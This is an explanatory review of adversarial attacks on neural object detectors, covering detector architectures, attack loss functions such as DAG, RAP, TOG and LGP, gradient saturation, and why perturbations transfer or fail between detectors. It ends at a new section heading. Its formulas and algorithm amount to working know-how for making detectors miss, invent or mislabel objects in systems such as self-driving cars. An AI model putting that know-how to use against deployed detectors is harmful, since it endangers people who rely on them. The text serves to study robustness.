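# Loss functions for transferable adversarial attacks on object detectors, and what the attacks show about machine perception

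## Object detectors, adversarial perturbations and transfer

An object detector, today almost always a neural network, takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label, such as "dog" or "stop sign", and a confidence score. Self-driving cars, surveillance cameras and medical imaging tools all use detectors. An adversarial attack changes an image's pixels, often by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that the detector misses objects, invents them or mislabels them. An attacker normally needs access to some detector to compute the change, but the altered image sometimes also misleads detectors the attacker never had access to, with different designs or training data. Researchers call this transfer. It matters for security because it allows attacks on detectors whose inner workings are secret. It also matters for the study of machine perception. If the same change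 misleads two networks that different people built in different ways, the networks probably respond to some of the same image features, which researchers would like to identify.

Research on adversarial examples began with image classifiers, which give a single label to a whole image. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and reported that the same altered images often fooled networks with other architectures or other training data. In 2017, Xie, Wang and colleagues extended the work to detectors in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, which introduced an attack named Dense Adversary Generation and tested its transfer between networks. It was still unclear whether results on classifiers would carry over to detectors. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*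 (October 2017) pointed out that a well-known attack on stop signs had fooled only a classifier that received cropped pictures of signs, and reported that ordinary detectors still found the same signs rather well. By December, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) described patterns, computed on one detector, that fooled a second one without modification, but these patterns had to disrupt the surface of the sign heavily.

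### From an image to a list of boxes

Most detectors have a backbone that extracts features from the image, a neck that combines those features across scales, and a head that outputs boxes and labels. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector that can take a photograph of 1000 by 600 pixels as input.

The backbone is a convolutional network, a stack of layers that each apply the same small filters at every position of their input. It turns the photograph into a feature map, a grid of about 60 by 40 positions with several hundred numbers at each. Neighbouring grid positions lie 16 pixels apart in the image, a distance known as the stride. Ren and colleagues started with a network already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. YOLO and DETR, the two other detectors described below, also started with networks trained this way. Detectors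 with very different heads may therefore begin from closely related features.

The original Faster R-CNN has no neck and works from one feature map. Many later detectors use a feature pyramid network as the neck, which produces several maps at different resolutions. *LipSSD* (2026), a study of detectors hardened against attack, describes a detector called FCOS that uses five maps with strides of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 pixels. The finer maps are used for small objects and the coarser ones for large objects.

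The head of Faster R-CNN places nine reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes at each of the 60 by 40 positions, which makes roughly 20,000 anchors. For each one, it outputs an objectness score, which rates whether the box contains an object of any kind, and four numbers that shift and resize the anchor to fit the object. Many of the resulting candidate boxes cover the same object.

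The detector removes duplicate candidate boxes by measuring how much they overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one of them 20 pixels to the right of the other, share 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. Non-maximum suppression keeps the candidate with the highest score, deletes every other candidate whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats this on the remaining candidates. Ren and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7, which left about 2,000 candidates per image. A second part of the head takes the few hundred with the highest scores, assigns each a class and adjusts its box again. The detector then applies suppression once more, discards candidates below a minimum confidence, and returns the rest to the user.

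Mean average precision (mAP), the usual measure of a detector's accuracy, also depends on IoU. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps a real object by at least some IoU, often 0.5; a second box on the same object counts as wrong. Suppose the test images contain four dogs, and the detector returns five "dog" boxes which, from most to least confident, are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. The precision at each correct box is the share of boxes up to that point that are correct, which gives 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The detector misses the fourth dog, which contributes zero. The average precision for dogs is then (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or about 0.69. If the average precision for cats is 0.51, the mAP over the two classes is 0.60. Definitions vary slightly, and *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues,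 2024) also averages over several IoU thresholds.

If an attack hides the dog in the second box, the average precision for dogs drops to 0.42. If a different attack leaves every correct box alone but adds one false detection of a dog at the top of the ranking, the average precision drops to 0.44. These failures have little in common, but they have nearly the same effect on the score, which is one reason some researchers have devised more specialised metrics.

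### Two-stage, one-stage and transformer detectors

Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector, which proposes regions and then classifies them. One-stage detectors output boxes and labels in a single pass. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first YOLO, which divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all. Training pushes a box's confidence towards zero where there is no object, and otherwise towards the IoU between the predicted and true boxes. YOLO's objectness score thus combines whether an object is present with how well the box fits. With so few boxes, duplicates are a minor problem, and non-maximum suppression adds only 2 to 3 points of mAP. The name YOLO now covers a long series of detectors, some with anchors (YOLOv4) and some without (YOLOX).

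FCOS, from 2019, uses neither anchors nor proposals, as the review *One-Stage Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. At every location on its feature maps, it predicts class scores, a box and a "centreness" value, which estimates how close the location is to the centre of an object. For the 1000 by 600 photograph, the five maps have more than 12,000 locations in total, and each produces a candidate detection.

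Transformer detectors handle candidates differently. A transformer is a network of attention layers, each of which updates every element of a sequence with information from all the others. Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) built the first widely used transformer detector, DETR, in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*. A convolutional backbone produces a feature map, a transformer encoder processes the map as a sequence, and a transformer decoder combines the result with a fixed set of learned vectors called object queries. DETR uses 100 queries for COCO, the most common detection benchmark. Each query yields either one box with a class or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs every real object with exactly one query, and the loss penalizes any other query that reports the same object. *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) attributes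 the lack of duplicates to this pairing together with the attention between queries, which can learn to remove repeated detections. DETR therefore needs no non-maximum suppression.

DINO, a descendant of DETR, trains partly on deliberately displaced copies of the true boxes. According to *A Survey of Visual Transformers* (2021), DINO assigns "no object" to copies that lie too far from the original, which avoids redundant predictions when several reference points are close to one object.

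In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) found that modern attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors such as DINO. "Transformer" can refer to different parts of a detector. In DETR, it means the encoder and decoder on top of an ordinary convolutional backbone. Other detectors combine a two-stage head with Swin, a backbone made of attention layers. DINO comes with either kind of backbone, so it may be a transformer in part or throughout. Surveys also often group DETR with one-stage, anchor-free detectors such as FCOS. The poor transfer could be due to the backbone, the head, or the one-to-one training that replaces non-maximum suppression, and one cannot tell which without knowing exactly what each detector consists of.

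### The training loss

Training adjusts a detector's parameters $\theta$ to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the output for an image $x$ lies from the hand-made labels $y$. In most detectors the loss is a weighted sum of a classification, a localisation and an objectness term:

$$L(x,y;\theta)=\lambda_{\text{cls}}L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda_{\text{loc}}L_{\text{loc}}+\lambda_{\text{obj}}L_{\text{obj}}$$

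Winter and colleagues write the terms in a typical form:

$$L_{\text{cls}}=-\sum_{i\in O}\sum_{c=1}^{C}y_i^{(c)}\log\hat p_i^{(c)}$$

$$L_{\text{loc}}=\sum_{i\in O}\ \sum_{j\in\{x,y,w,h\}}s\big(b_i^{(j)}-\hat b_i^{(j)}\big)$$

$$L_{\text{obj}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[o_i\log\hat o_i+(1-o_i)\log(1-\hat o_i)\big]$$

A hat marks a prediction. $N$ is the number of candidates, and $O$ is the subset that the training procedure matches to real objects. For candidate $i$, $y_i^{(c)}$ is 1 if the true class is $c$ and 0 otherwise, $b_i$ contains the centre, width and height of the true box, and $o_i$ is 1 if an object is present. The function $s(z)$ equals $0.5z^2$ when $|z|<1$ and $|z|-0.5$ otherwise, so that a few badly placed boxes do not dominate the sum.

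Real detectors differ from this template. YOLO uses squared errors throughout, multiplies the box terms by 5 and halves the confidence term for boxes without an object, because empty cells would otherwise outweigh the rest of the loss. FCOS trains centreness where others train objectness. DETR's box loss combines the absolute error in the coordinates with a measure related to IoU. DETR treats "no object" as another class and has no separate objectness term, so an attack that works by lowering objectness scores has no exact counterpart on it.

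The classification and localisation terms cover only the matched boxes, while the objectness term covers all candidate boxes. An attacker who maximises the whole loss will push objectness down on real objects and up on empty background, so the detector will probably miss some real objects and report others that don't exist. Attackers who want a more specific effect have to choose or rewrite the terms.

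### Computing a perturbation

Whereas training changes $\theta$, an attack keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes the image. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ such that the altered image $x+\delta$ increases an attack loss, which may be the training loss or some other function of what the detector computes. A perturbation budget $\epsilon$ keeps the change small. It usually caps the largest absolute change to any pixel value, written $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$, where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the L-infinity norm. With pixel values from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 lets each value change by up to 8 in either direction.

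The detector on which the attacker computes the perturbation is the surrogate. Almost every attack discussed below uses some version of this procedure:

> Input: image $x$, labels $y$, surrogate with parameters $\theta$, attack loss $L$, budget $\epsilon$, step size $\alpha$, number of steps $T$.
>
> 1. Set $x_0=x$.
> 2. For $t=0,1,\dots,T-1$, compute the gradient $g_t=\nabla_x L(x_t,y;\theta)$ and set $x_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)\big)$.
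> 3. Return $x_T$.

The gradient gives, for every pixel value, how fast the loss would rise as that value increased. The sign function keeps only the direction. If the loss were linear in the pixels, the sign would be enough to find the best perturbation under an L-infinity budget, which shifts every value by the full allowance in the direction of its gradient's sign. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then clips any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from the original or outside the valid range. An attacker who wants to lower a loss subtracts the step instead of adding it.

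With a single step of size $\epsilon$, this is the fast gradient sign method of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced the repeated version with small steps, each of which changed a pixel value by one level. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran the procedure on small image classifiers from 100,000 random starting points around the same image. The final losses were close together, but the directions of any two perturbations were nearly at right angles. Many different perturbations are therefore about equally good against the surrogate, and the attacker can't use the surrogate's loss to pick out those that would also work on other models.

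Computing a perturbation in more steps can make it transfer less well. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), Dong, Liao and colleagues computed perturbations on a classifier called Inception-v3 and tested them on a related one, Inception-v4. The one-step method made Inception-v3 misclassify 72.3% of images and Inception-v4 28.2%. The multi-step method raised the rate on Inception-v3 to 100% but lowered it on Inception-v4 to 22.8%. Dong and colleagues describe this as overfitting because the perturbation exploits quirks of the surrogate that other networks lack, much as an overfitted network memorises its training data.

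Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running total of all the gradients so far, $g_{t+1}=\mu g_t+\nabla_x L/\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, which steadies the updates and helps the search escape poor local maxima. It raised the success rate on Inception-v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%. Random input transformation resizes and pads the image differently before each gradient computation, so the perturbation cannot depend on one exact alignment of pixels. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, tested it on the same pair of classifiers. Success on Inception-v4 rose from 14.8% to 35.5%, and to 63.9% when momentum was added. The two papers start from different baselines, so their percentages are comparable only within each paper. Neither technique changes the attack loss, so when an attack on a detector combines a new loss with momentum,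 some of its transfer may come from the momentum. Only a comparison of the new and old losses under the same optimiser can separate the two effects.

### Access and outcomes

The target detector is the one the finished image is tested on. In a white-box attack, the attacker has its parameters and gradients, so the surrogate and target detector can be the same network. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither. Some authors let a black-box attacker send images to the target detector and see its outputs, but pure transfer requires no queries. Some authors use the term grey-box when the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. In their 2017 work on detection and segmentation, Xie and colleagues separately tested transfer between networks with the same architecture but different training data, between architectures, and between tasks. They found transfer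 strongest when the architecture was the same.

Attacks also differ in their goals. Vanishing makes the detector miss objects, fabrication makes it report objects that do not exist, and mislabelling makes it give real objects the wrong class. In many attacks, any error counts as success. Nguyen and colleagues give a simple method for each of the three goals. An attack can lower the objectness of candidate boxes for vanishing, raise it for fabrication, or minimise the training loss with a false label in place of the true one for mislabelling. An attack is "targeted" if the attacker chooses the false label in advance. This sense of the word is unrelated to the term "target detector".

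### Why detectors are harder to attack than classifiers

An attack on a classifier has to change only one prediction, but a detector produces many candidate boxes for a single object. Faster R-CNN's training counts every anchor whose IoU with a dog exceeds 0.7 as a positive example, so several neighbouring anchors learn to detect the same dog. Non-maximum suppression normally removes all but the highest-scoring box. If the best box scores 0.98 and the runner-up 0.95, and a perturbation ruins only the best one, the runner-up is no longer suppressed and appears in the output at almost the same place. To make the dog vanish, the attacker has to push every such candidate below the confidence threshold.

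Xie and colleagues observed in 2017 that an image with $K$ pixels has on the order of $K^2$ possible boxes. In a two-stage detector, the altered image also produces new proposals, which the network may classify correctly even if the attack makes it misclassify all the old ones. To address this, they raised the IoU threshold for non-maximum suppression from 0.70 to 0.90 while computing the perturbation. This left about 3,000 proposals per image instead of about 300, enough for most probable boxes to lie within a few pixels of one that the attack already covered.

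That solution depends on the surrogate's candidates. The target detector may use a different grid of anchors, no anchors, or a hundred queries, and a perturbation that suppresses the surrogate's boxes might not suppress the target's. DETR may not even have a runner-up. If an attack suppresses the query that would have detected the dog, whether another query detects it instead depends on what the attention layers have learned, not on a fixed rule.

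The difficulty is also limited to hiding and relabelling objects. Having many candidates makes fabricating an object easier, because only one of the thousands over empty background has to cross the threshold.

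## Losses computed on the detector's outputs

The most direct attack losses use the class scores, objectness scores and box coordinates that a detector's head outputs. Most of them are sums over candidate boxes. If the loss depends on one raw score $z_i$ per box, its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{i\in S}w_i\,\nabla_x z_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $S$ is the set of boxes that the attacker selects. A raw score, or logit, is the number that the network converts into a probability using the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, or its multi-class counterpart, softmax. The loss formula determines the weights $w_i$, and the surrogate's layers determine how each score depends on the pixels. Terms for box coordinates work the same way. Output-based attacks differ mainly in how they choose $S$ and $w_i$.

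### Dense Adversary Generation

Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), the 2017 attack by Xie and colleagues, tries to make Faster R-CNN misclassify every proposal that covers an object. For each image it draws a random permutation of the classes, so that all dogs might have to become bicycles and all bicycles chairs. If $f_c(x,i)$ is the raw score of class $c$ for proposal $i$, $l_i$ the true class and $l'_i$ the false one, DAG minimises

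$$L_{\text{DAG}}=\sum_{i\in S}\big[f_{l_i}(x,i)-f_{l'_i}(x,i)\big]$$

DAG considers proposals whose IoU with a real object and confidence in that object's class both exceed 0.1. Because these thresholds are loose and DAG weakens non-maximum suppression, it attacks many overlapping boxes per object. At each step, $S$ contains only the proposals that the surrogate still classifies correctly. DAG sums their gradients and scales the result so that no pixel value changes by more than 0.5. It stops when $S$ is empty or after 150 steps. Against Faster R-CNN, it needed an average of 47 steps with a ZFNet backbone and 41 with a VGG16 backbone, both of which are older image classifiers.

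On PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 object classes, DAG lowered the ZFNet version's mAP from 58.7 to 3.6 and the VGG16 version's from 69.1 to 5.9. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbation, the ZFNet version still scored 58.3, so the effect depends on the spatial pattern and not just on the amount of noise. Perturbations computed on the ZFNet version lowered the VGG16 version's mAP only from 69.1 to 66.0. The two detectors have the same type of head and the same rules for proposing boxes, so a different backbone was enough to block most of the transfer. DAG transferred much better between detectors that had the same architecture but different training data.

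### Gradient saturation

DAG's use of raw scores affects which objects it attacks. Suppose an image contains two objects, each covered by one box, with objectness logits of 6 and 0. The sigmoid turns these into probabilities of 0.998 and 0.5. An attacker who wants both objects to vanish could maximise the training loss for a box that contains an object, minimise the training loss for a box labelled "no object", or simply minimise the logit. All three push both scores down, but with different weights:

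| Attack loss | Weight | $z=6$ | $z=0$ | $z=-4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise $-\log\sigma(z)$ | $1-\sigma(z)$ | 0.0025 | 0.5 | 0.982 |
| Minimise $-\log(1-\sigma(z))$ | $\sigma(z)$ | 0.998 | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| Minimise $z$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Maximising the training loss gives the uncertain object about 200 times the weight of the confident one. The training loss is almost flat where the detector is correct and confident, so its gradient there is close to zero, an effect known as saturation. This would hardly matter if the confident object were alone in the image, because the attack discards the gradient's overall size by rescaling it or taking only its sign. But when the loss sums several boxes, the uncertain object determines the direction of the step at every pixel except those to which the confident object's score is about 200 times more sensitive than the uncertain object's.

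The imbalance grows as the attack proceeds. Once the uncertain object's logit has fallen to −4, the object is well hidden, but its weight under the first loss has risen to 0.98, so the attack pushes hardest on a box it no longer needs to change. Under the "no object" loss, the hidden box's weight falls to 0.018, so the boxes that are still detected mostly determine the step. A plain logit loss keeps pushing hidden boxes as hard as visible ones. DAG avoids this by dropping each box once the attack on it has succeeded.

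An object's weight in the attack also depends on how many boxes cover it. Suppose 40 boxes with logits of 6 cover a large car, and one box with a logit of 0 covers a distant pedestrian. If the attacker maximises the training loss, the car's boxes have a combined weight of 0.1 and the pedestrian's box has a weight of 0.5. The logit loss gives every box equal weight, so the totals are 40 and 1. This favours objects with many boxes, and an attacker who wants equal weight per object has to select the same number of boxes for each.

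Small changes to a formula can bring saturation back. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) restate DAG's loss with probabilities in place of raw scores. The slope of the sigmoid is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, so a loss on sigmoid probabilities would weight the two objects in the example by 0.0025 and 0.25. A reimplementation of the restated formula could perform quite differently from the original DAG.

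### The attack on region proposals

Many two-stage detectors classify objects in different ways but use a similar region proposal network, the part that outputs objectness scores and adjusts the anchors. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, therefore attacked this part alone. Their attack, often abbreviated RAP, minimises

$$L_{\text{RAP}}=\sum_{i\in S}\log s_i+\sum_{i\in S}\ \sum_{k\in\{x,y,w,h\}}\big(\Delta_i^{(k)}-\tau\big)^2$$

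where $s_i=\sigma(z_i)$ is the objectness of proposal $i$ and $\Delta_i$ contains the four numbers that shift and resize its anchor. The "label loss" on the left lowers objectness. The "shape loss" on the right pushes the four numbers towards an absurdly large value, $\tau=100{,}000$, so that any surviving proposals end up in the wrong place. $S$ contains the proposals whose IoU with a real object exceeds 0.1 and whose objectness exceeds 0.4.

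The label loss weights each box by $1-\sigma(z_i)$, so it saturates in the same way as the training loss. The selection rule offsets much of this. Uncertain boxes soon fall below the 0.4 threshold and leave the sum. Because RAP rescales every step to a fixed length, the confident boxes that remain then receive full-size steps. Saturation therefore mostly delays the attack on confident boxes, which is harmless if enough of the 210 steps RAP allows are left.

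The two terms also differ greatly in scale. The anchor adjustments are usually small, so the slope of the shape loss is close to $-2\tau$, or −200,000, for every box. The weights in the label loss never exceed 0.6. Taken literally, the published formula and settings make RAP mainly an attack on box coordinates, because nearly all of the gradient comes from the shape loss. RAP also gives all selected boxes about the same weight, much as a logit loss does.

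On the COCO benchmark, RAP lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone from 59.2 to 5.1. The same perturbations lowered the mAP of a version with a ResNet-50 backbone from 59.5 to 47.9, and that of R-FCN, a two-stage detector with a different second stage, from 60.1 to 54.5. Random noise lowered mAP by less than one point. All six detectors in the experiment had region proposal networks, so the results cannot show whether an attack on proposals affects detectors without such networks.

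Zhang and Wang (2019) ran DAG and RAP on one-stage detectors in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, although Chow and colleagues describe both attacks as applicable only to two-stage detectors. On SSD, which has anchors but no separate proposal stage, DAG lowered the mAP from 72.1 to 0.3 and RAP lowered it to 6.6. DAG's loss requires only scores for a set of boxes, and RAP's also requires their coordinates, so a one-stage detector's candidate boxes can take the place of proposals.

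### TOG

TOG (targeted objectness gradient) is a family of attacks by Chow and colleagues that reuse the surrogate's training loss with different labels. In the table below, $O$ is the list of real objects, $O^*$ is the same list with false classes chosen by the attacker, and $\varnothing$ is an empty list.

| Outcome | Loss | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | $L(x,O)$ | maximise |
| Vanishing | $L_{\text{obj}}(x,\varnothing)$ | minimise |
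| Fabrication | $L_{\text{obj}}(x,\varnothing)$ | maximise |
| Mislabelling | $L(x,O^*)$ | minimise |

TOG applies each loss term to the same boxes as in training. For mislabelling, Chow and colleagues keep the true boxes and objectness labels, to change an object's class without moving its box. Each attack took 10 steps with a perturbation budget of 8 out of 255.

With an empty list of objects, every box counts as background and has a weight of $\sigma(z)$, so TOG's vanishing attack concentrates on confident detections. Fabrication uses the same gradient with the opposite sign. This gradient suits fabrication less well because the largest weights at first fall on real objects that the detector already reports, while a background box with a logit of −6 has a weight of only 0.0025. The scores of the background boxes closest to the threshold rise first, and their weights increase as they do.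 The attack still works because only a few of the thousands of background boxes have to cross the threshold.

Any error counts as a success for the general attack, including false detections, and its objectness term gives little weight to objects detected with high confidence. In the Faster R-CNN examples that Chow and colleagues show, the detector missed all the real objects in four images. It reported false objects in three of them and nothing in the fourth.

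Maximising the classification loss does not reliably make objects vanish. Many detectors compute a separate sigmoid score for each class, and an object disappears only when its highest score falls below the threshold. Raising the classification loss lowers the true class's score but raises the others, so the object may stay in the output under a different label. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the gradients and concludes that classification loss is generally only an indirect way to hide or relabel objects.

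TOG reduced the mAP of five YOLOv3, SSD and Faster R-CNN detectors on PASCAL VOC to between 0.4 and 2.6. In one example from Chow and colleagues, a vanishing perturbation computed on one version of SSD also hid both objects from a higher-resolution version. The same perturbation caused errors on a YOLOv3 detector, but not the intended ones, so a perturbation may transfer even when its specific outcome does not.

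### Category-wise attacks on anchor-free detectors

Some detectors, such as CenterNet, use neither proposals nor anchors. CenterNet computes a heatmap for each class, whose peaks mark object centres, and predicts a box size at each peak. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Adversarial Examples for Anchor Free Object Detection*, first attacked only the heatmap pixels that had produced correct detections. All of those pixels changed class, yet the mAP hardly fell. In one image, a neighbouring pixel became the new peak and produced almost the same box. In another, the detector found new peaks at the centres of a person's upper and lower halves and labelled both "person".

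Almost all of the replacement pixels had initially scored just below CenterNet's detection threshold. Liao and colleagues therefore lowered the threshold for the attack so that $S$ also included these "runner-up" pixels. These pixels play much the same role as the overlapping proposals that DAG attacks.

The dense version of the attack sums the cross-entropy loss, the standard classification loss, over the selected pixels of each class. It divides each class's gradient by its largest entry, then sums the results and takes the sign. If an image contains a very confident car and several uncertain pedestrians, this rescaling keeps the pedestrians' larger gradients from outweighing the car's. Saturation can still favour one pedestrian over another, because all pedestrians are rescaled together. The sparse version attacks one class at a time and tries to alter as few image pixels as possible.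 It altered less than 1% of them on average.

Liao and colleagues saved the altered images as JPEG files before testing transfer, which destroys fine detail. On PASCAL VOC, the dense attack lowered the mAP of its surrogate, CenterNet with a DLA34 backbone, from 77 to 7, and that of Faster R-CNN from 71 to 53. The sparse attack was much weaker on the surrogate, which still scored 41, but it transferred better, lowering Faster R-CNN to 44. The two attacks use different optimisers and distribute their changes differently, so the comparison doesn't show which difference improved transfer.

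### Conflicts between classification and localisation

Several of these losses combine a classification term with a localisation term. Zhang and Wang computed the two terms' gradients separately on SSD and compared them pixel by pixel. Attacking either task also damaged the other, presumably because both depend on the same backbone. But the two gradients differed in size and often pointed in different directions.

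Attacking classification and localisation together can raise the total loss more than attacking either alone, but do less damage to each task than an attack devoted to it. Suppose an image has three pixels, with classification gradient (4, 2, −1) and localisation gradient (4, −1, 2). A step of size 1 along the signs of the classification gradient, (+, +, −), raises the classification loss by 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 and the localisation loss by 4 − 1 − 2 = 1. A step based on localisation alone raises the localisation loss by 7 and the classification loss by 1. The sum of the gradients is (8, 1, 1), and a step along its signs, (+, +, +), raises each loss by 5, for a total of 10 instead of 8.

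Now suppose the localisation gradient is ten times larger, (40, −10, 20). The sum is (44, −8, 19), and its signs, (+, −, +), are the same as those of the localisation gradient, so the classification term no longer affects the step. RAP's shape loss could overwhelm its label loss in the same way.

Single-task attacks succeeded despite the conflict when the attacker had full access to the detector. With a perturbation budget of 8, Zhang and Wang lowered SSD's mAP from 72.1 to 1.5 by attacking classification alone and to 0.0 by attacking localisation alone. The conflict had clearer effects in adversarial training, which trains a detector on perturbed images to make it more robust. A detector trained on attacks against the combined loss scored 38.7 on clean images and 18.3 under a classification attack. When Zhang and Wang instead computed a separate attack for each task and trained on whichever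 raised the total loss more, the detector scored 48.0 on clean images and 29.1 under the classification attack.

Later work found similar problems. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) reports that attacks on the total loss worked poorly in its training method, and it also keeps only one of the two single-task attacks. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) found that on YOLOv4 the gradient of the objectness loss is also misaligned with those of the other two losses. None of these experiments measures whether conflict reduces transfer, but it might, because a term that does not affect the step on the surrogate cannot contribute to the attack on the target detector.

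### Losses intended for any detector

*Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents LGP, an attack designed to run on many kinds of detector. LGP uses the boxes and class scores that a detector outputs before any non-maximum suppression. For each real object, it selects the five boxes with the highest IoU and the five with the highest scores. At later steps, it attacks the boxes in the new output that best match the original selection. This keeps the selection stable as the image changes and gives every object a similar number of boxes.

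LGP's loss has three terms, all meant to make the detector miss objects. On COCO, the shape term pushes the width and height of each box towards a tenth of their size. The location term reduces the box's IoU with the real object and moves the box's centre away from it. The class term raises the raw score for "background", or uses cross-entropy on detectors that have no such score. A further penalty limits visible changes to the image, especially outside the objects that the detector still finds.

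With nearly identical settings, LGP worked on sixteen detectors. It lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 51.0 to 1.5 and that of Deformable DETR, a transformer detector, from 60.7 to 12.3. On Faster R-CNN, Li, Xu and colleagues also tried attacking all of the roughly 2,000 proposals instead, which left an mAP of 3.1, and attacking only the final detections, which left 3.2.

They also added the terms one at a time. With the class term alone, Faster R-CNN scored 10.2. Adding the shape term lowered the score to 4.4, and adding the location term lowered it to 2.4. Li, Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that a common goal reduces the conflict between tasks. But the shape term also nearly doubled the perturbation's visibility, measured as a statistical distance between original and altered images, from 0.62 to 1.16. Part of the drop from 10.2 to 4.4 may therefore come from a larger perturbation.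 The location term raised the distance only to 1.20, so its benefit is harder to explain by perturbation size.

*Generalized Loss-Function-Based Attacks for Object Detection Models* (Datta and Walter, 2025) proposes one algorithm for targeted attacks, Generalized Targeted Object Attacks (GTOA), and one for vanishing attacks, the Generalized Heuristic Object Suppression Technique (GHOST). Both optimise loss functions that, according to Datta and Walter, an attacker can apply to any detector with minimal adjustments. They report that the attacks are effective on various detectors.

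A loss that can be computed on any detector does not necessarily produce perturbations that transfer between detectors. An attacker could compute LGP separately on Faster R-CNN and on Deformable DETR and obtain two perturbations, each of which works only on the detector it was computed on.

### Overfitting to the head, or weak optimisation?

Output-based losses probably overfit to the surrogate's head. The gradient passes through the head before it reaches the backbone, so the attack can exploit weaknesses that exist only in the head's last few layers. The surrogate's anchors, matching rules and thresholds also determine which boxes enter the loss and often when the attack stops. Another detector may place its boxes elsewhere and compute their scores from different features. TOG perturbations computed on one YOLOv3 implementation have even failed on another.

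Some of the strongest evidence for this view comes from detectors with the same backbone architecture. Chow and colleagues computed TOG perturbations on Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone and tested them on SSD300 and SSD512, which also use VGG16. The mAP fell only from 76.1 to 75.8 on SSD300 and from 79.8 to 78.1 on SSD512. Image size explains part of this. Faster R-CNN used images of 600 by 600 pixels, and when Chow and colleagues reduced them to 300 by 300, its mAP under attack rose from 2.6 to 50.2. At 500 by 500, close to the input size of SSD512, its mAP was still only 15.1, so resizing cannot fully account for the attack's failure on SSD512.

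In the opposite direction, perturbations computed on SSD512 lowered Faster R-CNN from 67.4 to 36.0. The mismatch between the heads is the same in both directions, so it can't be the whole explanation. DAG failed to transfer between the ZFNet and VGG16 versions of Faster R-CNN even though their heads are similar, which also suggests that the backbone matters.

Weak optimisation is the main alternative explanation for DAG's poor transfer. DAG stops as soon as the surrogate misclassifies every selected box, so many boxes may be barely across the decision boundary, and a slight disturbance could undo the attack. When Liao and colleagues saved DAG's images as JPEG files, the mAP of DAG's own surrogate recovered to 60, compared with 71 on clean images. Early stopping is a more plausible cause of the poor transfer than the one they give, that DAG attacks only one proposal at a time, because DAG's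 update adds up the gradients of all the proposals not yet misclassified. In Chow and colleagues' tests on Faster R-CNN, the largest change to any pixel value was similar for DAG and TOG, but TOG's perturbations were more than twenty times larger in L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes).

Li, Xu and colleagues compared several attacks at a similar level of visibility, with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate. The table gives the mAP of four target detectors:

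| Target detector | No attack | TOG | DAG | LGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATSS | 54.0 | 20.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| FCOS | 54.0 | 27.5 | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| GFL | 59.0 | 42.7 | 32.7 | 34.2 |
| DetectoRS | 61.0 | 41.4 | 27.6 | 30.5 |

DAG transferred about as well as LGP, despite its simpler loss and its reliance on proposals. FCOS has neither proposals nor anchors, yet it lost four fifths of its mAP. Output-based losses can therefore transfer between very different heads, and at least some of DAG's earlier failures were probably due to small perturbations. But the surrogate and the targets all have ResNet-type backbones, which may have helped every attack in the table.

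An attack may transfer poorly because its optimisation is too weak or because it overfits to the surrogate's head. To tell which, researchers could train several heads on one frozen backbone and compute perturbations of equal size on each combination. If an attack works with one head and fails with another, the backbone cannot be the reason. They could then increase the number of steps, the budget or the momentum while keeping the loss and the selected boxes fixed. Transfer should improve if the optimisation was too weak. If the attack overfits to the head, the surrogate's loss should keep improving with little benefit on the other heads.

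The target detector's raw scores would be more informative than its mAP in such tests. Suppose a perturbation lowers the target detector's score for a dog from 6 to 1, and the detection threshold is 0. The detector still finds the dog and the mAP may not change, but the perturbation has affected something that both detectors use, and a stronger version might succeed. If the score stays at 6 however strong the perturbation becomes, the attack is exploiting something specific to the surrogate.

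## Losses computed on intermediate features

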